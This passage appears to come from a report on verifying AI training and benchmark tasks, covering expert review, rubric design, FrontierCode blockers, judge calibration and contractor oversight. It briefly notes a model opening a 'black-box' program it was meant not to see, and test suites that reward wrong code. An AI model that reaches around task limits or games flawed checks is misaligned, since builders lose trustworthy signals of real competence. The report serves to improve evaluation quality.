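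Checking only disagreements also biases the corrections in the models' favor. A correction can turn a model's failure into a success, but nobody reexamines an answer that matches the reference, even if both are wrong. Such a match is unlikely to happen by chance in *TheoPhysEval*, because its answers are hard to guess. A shared mistake is more plausible, because some contributors used AI tools to solve their own problems, and a human and a model can both rely on the same faulty formula in a published paper.

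A problem can have a correct reference answer but leave out information needed to reach it. The moderators of *TheoPhysEval* rewrote problems to have numerical answers. For instance, one question originally asked for a formula for the rate at which hypothetical particles called axions turn into light, and the moderators added specific masses and a velocity. After the final runs, an automated analysis found two problems that didn't fully specify their conventions. The team changed the grading key to accept the conventions that the tested models had used, but a later model could choose another valid convention and be marked wrong.

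The one problem that GPT-6 Astra did not solve may also be ambiguous. It requires finding a differential equation that produces a given curve. *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026) reports that no other model solved it either and that unclear wording made the search harder. Unwire.hk cites a report that the problem contains a trap. Unless a second expert can solve it from the wording alone, the failure is weak evidence that the model lacks the skill.

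### Rubrics and what professionals value

Much professional work has no single right answer, so a judging model scores it against a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. The judge may misapply the criteria, or the criteria may be wrong, and a better judge can fix only the first problem.

Suppose a rubric for the discharge letter gives 20 points each for the diagnosis, the medication list, the follow-up plan and clear language, and 10 points each for allergies and layout. A letter passes with 80 points. A letter that omits a severe penicillin allergy but is otherwise perfect earns 90 points and passes. Even a flawless judge would give it the same score, because the mistake is in the rubric's weights.

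Rubric writers do better when they have an example of a good answer. In a study that Gupta and Joshi summarize, a model trained with rubrics written from reference answers scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, compared with 32.0 when the rubrics were written without them. A likely reason is that a concrete answer reminds the writer of details that a general description of the task leaves out.

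Another study in the survey compared a weak and a strong judge in medical training. With the weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the model had not met grew from 39 to 65 percent. There was no such trend with the strong judge. But when other judges compared answers without a rubric, they rated the untrained model's answers higher on 78.4 percent of prompts. Those judges were also models and may have been biased, so a blind comparison by doctors would be more convincing.

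Criteria that reward the opposite of what the builder wants do more damage than missing criteria. In a third study, reversing the rubrics cut the score from 23.4 to 2.9, while incomplete rubrics lowered it only gradually. A builder with limited expert time should use it first to check whether any criterion rewards bad work, and then to look for criteria to add.

Reflection grades Beam's professional tasks, such as producing reports, spreadsheets and presentations, with rubrics made up of separately checkable criteria. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says that each criterion's weight reflects its professional consequences, and that some criteria subtract points for undesirable content. A submission earns a reward of 1 if its total score reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise.

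Reflection also had two judging models examine the same finished work. One graded it against the rubric, while the other ignored the rubric and judged whether the work achieved its professional purpose. If the discharge letter passed the rubric but the second judge flagged the missing allergy, the disagreement would expose a gap in the rubric. However, a model that lacks a doctor's understanding of what matters will miss the same omission in both roles. Doctors can catch such omissions by ranking a sample of real outputs.

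### Whether a maintainer would merge the change

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, includes professionals' acceptance criteria in its grading. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, which has 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. They defined what they would require of a change before merging it into the project.

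The maintainers divided their criteria into blockers, which a solution must meet before they would merge it, and lesser signs of quality such as readability. A solution that fails any blocker scores 0, and any other solution earns a weighted total. Points for good style therefore can't make up for a serious fault, as they could in the discharge letter's rubric.

Several checks go beyond ordinary tests. If a task asks the model to write tests, those tests must fail on the original, broken code, because a test that passes both before and after the repair doesn't detect the bug. Another check limits which files the model may change. When a correct solution uses unexpected names, a model adapts the tests to those names.

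One task asks for a new function, `LOG_WARNING`, that handles every warning the program prints. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The output was the same, so an ordinary test of the output would have accepted the solution. But if a developer later changed where the function sends its messages, only the first line of those warnings would go to the new place. The maintainer had marked this flaw as a blocker, so the solution failed.

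Before a task entered the benchmark, its writer tried to pass it with a deliberately bad solution and then with a valid solution unlike the reference. The writer also produced four solutions meant to earn different scores, to check that the rubric ranked them correctly. An experienced team leader and a Cognition researcher reviewed every task, and researchers solved a random subset. Lu and colleagues report an 81 percent improvement over SWE-Bench Pro, but this figure is only a rough guide because they apply it to false positives in one place and to all grading errors in another.

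Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) adds larger tasks and 43 percent more blockers. Many of its criteria test thoroughness. For example, if the instruction describes a bug in one part of the code and a related part has the same bug, the model should fix both. Such tasks are closer to real work than fully specified ones, but the maintainer has to judge whether a criterion tests a reasonable inference or imposes a hidden requirement. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at release, 45.5 percent.

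The reviewers often had to improve the original human work. In 80 percent of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, up from 60 percent in the first version. An automated agent also found a security flaw in one merged change, which Cognition reported to the project's maintainers after human review. A merged change is therefore a useful starting point for a reference solution, but it still needs checking.

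One maintainer's approval also doesn't show that every maintainer would accept a change. In METR's experiment, maintainers rejected almost a third of the changes their projects had already merged. If a training environment makes one person's preference a blocker, the model learns that preference as firmly as it learns to write correct code. A second maintainer could review the blockers without seeing the first one's reasons, and the builder could stop treating a requirement as a blocker if the two disagree on it.

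### Experts as calibrators of automated judges

Experts cannot spend forty hours on each task in a training set of a million tasks, so builders have them check the models that check the tasks. For Beam's command-line tasks, a judging model applied more than 15 quality checks to every task, such as whether the tests matched the instruction. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says that expert annotators measured how well the checks worked and found cases where the model's judgment did not match what a check was meant to detect. Reflection then revised the definition of the check.

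The definitions also changed when people noticed new kinds of defects. For example, some synthetic tasks gave the model a "black-box" program whose code it was not supposed to see, but the model could open the program and reconstruct the code. One such discovery can improve the check for every later task, so it can help more than an expert's repair of a single task.

A builder can use a small set of expert labels to estimate how many defects remain. Let *c* be the share of defective tasks that the judge flags and *b* the share of sound tasks that it flags by mistake, both measured against the experts' labels. If *d* is the true share of defective tasks, the judge flags a share

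*f* = *cd* + *b*(1 − *d*), so *d* = (*f* − *b*) / (*c* − *b*).

If the judge flags 20 percent of all tasks, catches 80 percent of defective ones and wrongly flags 10 percent of sound ones, then about 14 percent of the tasks are defective. Only 57 percent of the flagged tasks are defective, as are 3.6 percent of the unflagged ones. These estimates assume that the experts are right and that the labeled tasks resemble the rest. They become unreliable if the builder starts generating a new type of task without collecting new labels.

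For synthetic professional work, Reflection relied more on independent models. One family of models both wrote the tasks and judged them during writing, so a different family then voted three times on five kinds of defect. Only about 42 percent of the tasks passed. A second family can catch mistakes specific to the first, but both may lack information about how an accountant or a nurse would use the result.

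### Managing experts who use models themselves

Reviewers and task writers need supervision too. One founder told Barber and Denain that the difficulty of producing more tasks at the required quality limited the company's revenue. A researcher said the grunt work of the business was motivating contractors and checking their work, including whether they have a model do it.

A contractor who has a model do the task may still deliver a correct answer, but the builder loses the independent check it paid for. If two experts are each wrong on 10 percent of tasks and their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on only 1 percent. If they both copy from a model with the same error rate, they give the same wrong answer on 10 percent. High agreement between contractors can therefore be a sign that they are copying from the same model.

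Banning models completely would also have a drawback, since a model found mistakes that the physicists had missed. A better rule is for contractors to record their own solution before consulting a model. Builders can check compliance by watching a sample of the work or asking contractors to explain particular steps. They can also include a few tasks with known defects, because someone who just copies a model's reply may not report the defects.

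Pay can encourage careful work. METR paid its maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews as high quality. Paying per task would reward speed instead. Task writers also need more than subject knowledge. One founder told Barber and Denain that subject knowledge and prompting skill matter more than expertise in machine learning, and a researcher added that task writers need to know how people actually use the tools.

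Models also produce work faster than people can check it. Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟* describes an experiment in which two models chose a topic in high-energy physics and drafted a research paper within hours. People took weeks to check the draft and its calculations. Builders who generate expert-level tasks automatically may face a similar imbalance, so they have to use expert time where it finds the most defects.

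### Full review, sampling and disputed cases

The computer-use recordings provide a rare figure for review time. Reviewers spent 212.5 hours on the 850 swapped examples, exactly 15 minutes each, which looks more like a standard allowance than a measured time. The recordings averaged about 12 minutes, so checking the work took slightly longer than doing it. At 15 minutes per task, reviewing Beam's pool of nearly one million tasks would take about 250,000 hours, or a year's work for 125 people.

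Suppose a smaller set of 10,000 tasks contains 800 defective ones, and an expert needs 15 minutes per task and notices 90 percent of defects. Suppose also that models disagree with the reference on 1,500 tasks, including 600 of the defective ones.

| Method | Tasks reviewed | Hours | Defects found | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 10,000 | 2,500 | 720 | Mistakes that the reviewer shares with the task's writer |
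| Random sample | 300 | 75 | About 22 | Nearly all individual defects, and flaws confined to a small family of tasks |
| Disputed cases | 1,500 | 375 | 540 | Defects on which the models and the reference agree |

In this example, reviewing disputed cases takes 0.7 hours per defect found, compared with about 3.5 hours for the other two methods. The advantage depends entirely on how well disagreement predicts defects, so it would shrink for a weak model, because most of that model's disagreements with the reference are its own mistakes.

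Two results in Gupta and Joshi's survey favor targeted checking. In one study, researchers trained models on the models' own majority answers, which often ends in collapse. Adding correct labels for 20 percent of the problems prevented the collapse when the researchers chose those problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random. In another study, researchers used 16 sample programs per task to predict which test suites would accept wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of the measured reward for wrong programs.

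Full review is easiest to justify for small sets of expensive tasks. Tasks typically cost 200 to 2,000 dollars each, so a 15-minute review adds little to the cost, although a subtle physics calculation might take a day to check. Complicated tasks may need two reviewers, which doubles the cost of review and still doesn't help when both make the same mistake.

Unlike the other method that saves expert time, random sampling estimates how many defects remain in tasks nobody has questioned. In the example, the 8,500 undisputed tasks still contain 200 defective ones. An expert who spent 75 hours reviewing 300 of them would find about six. If all six came from the same template, the builder could then review the rest of that template's tasks instead of all 8,500.
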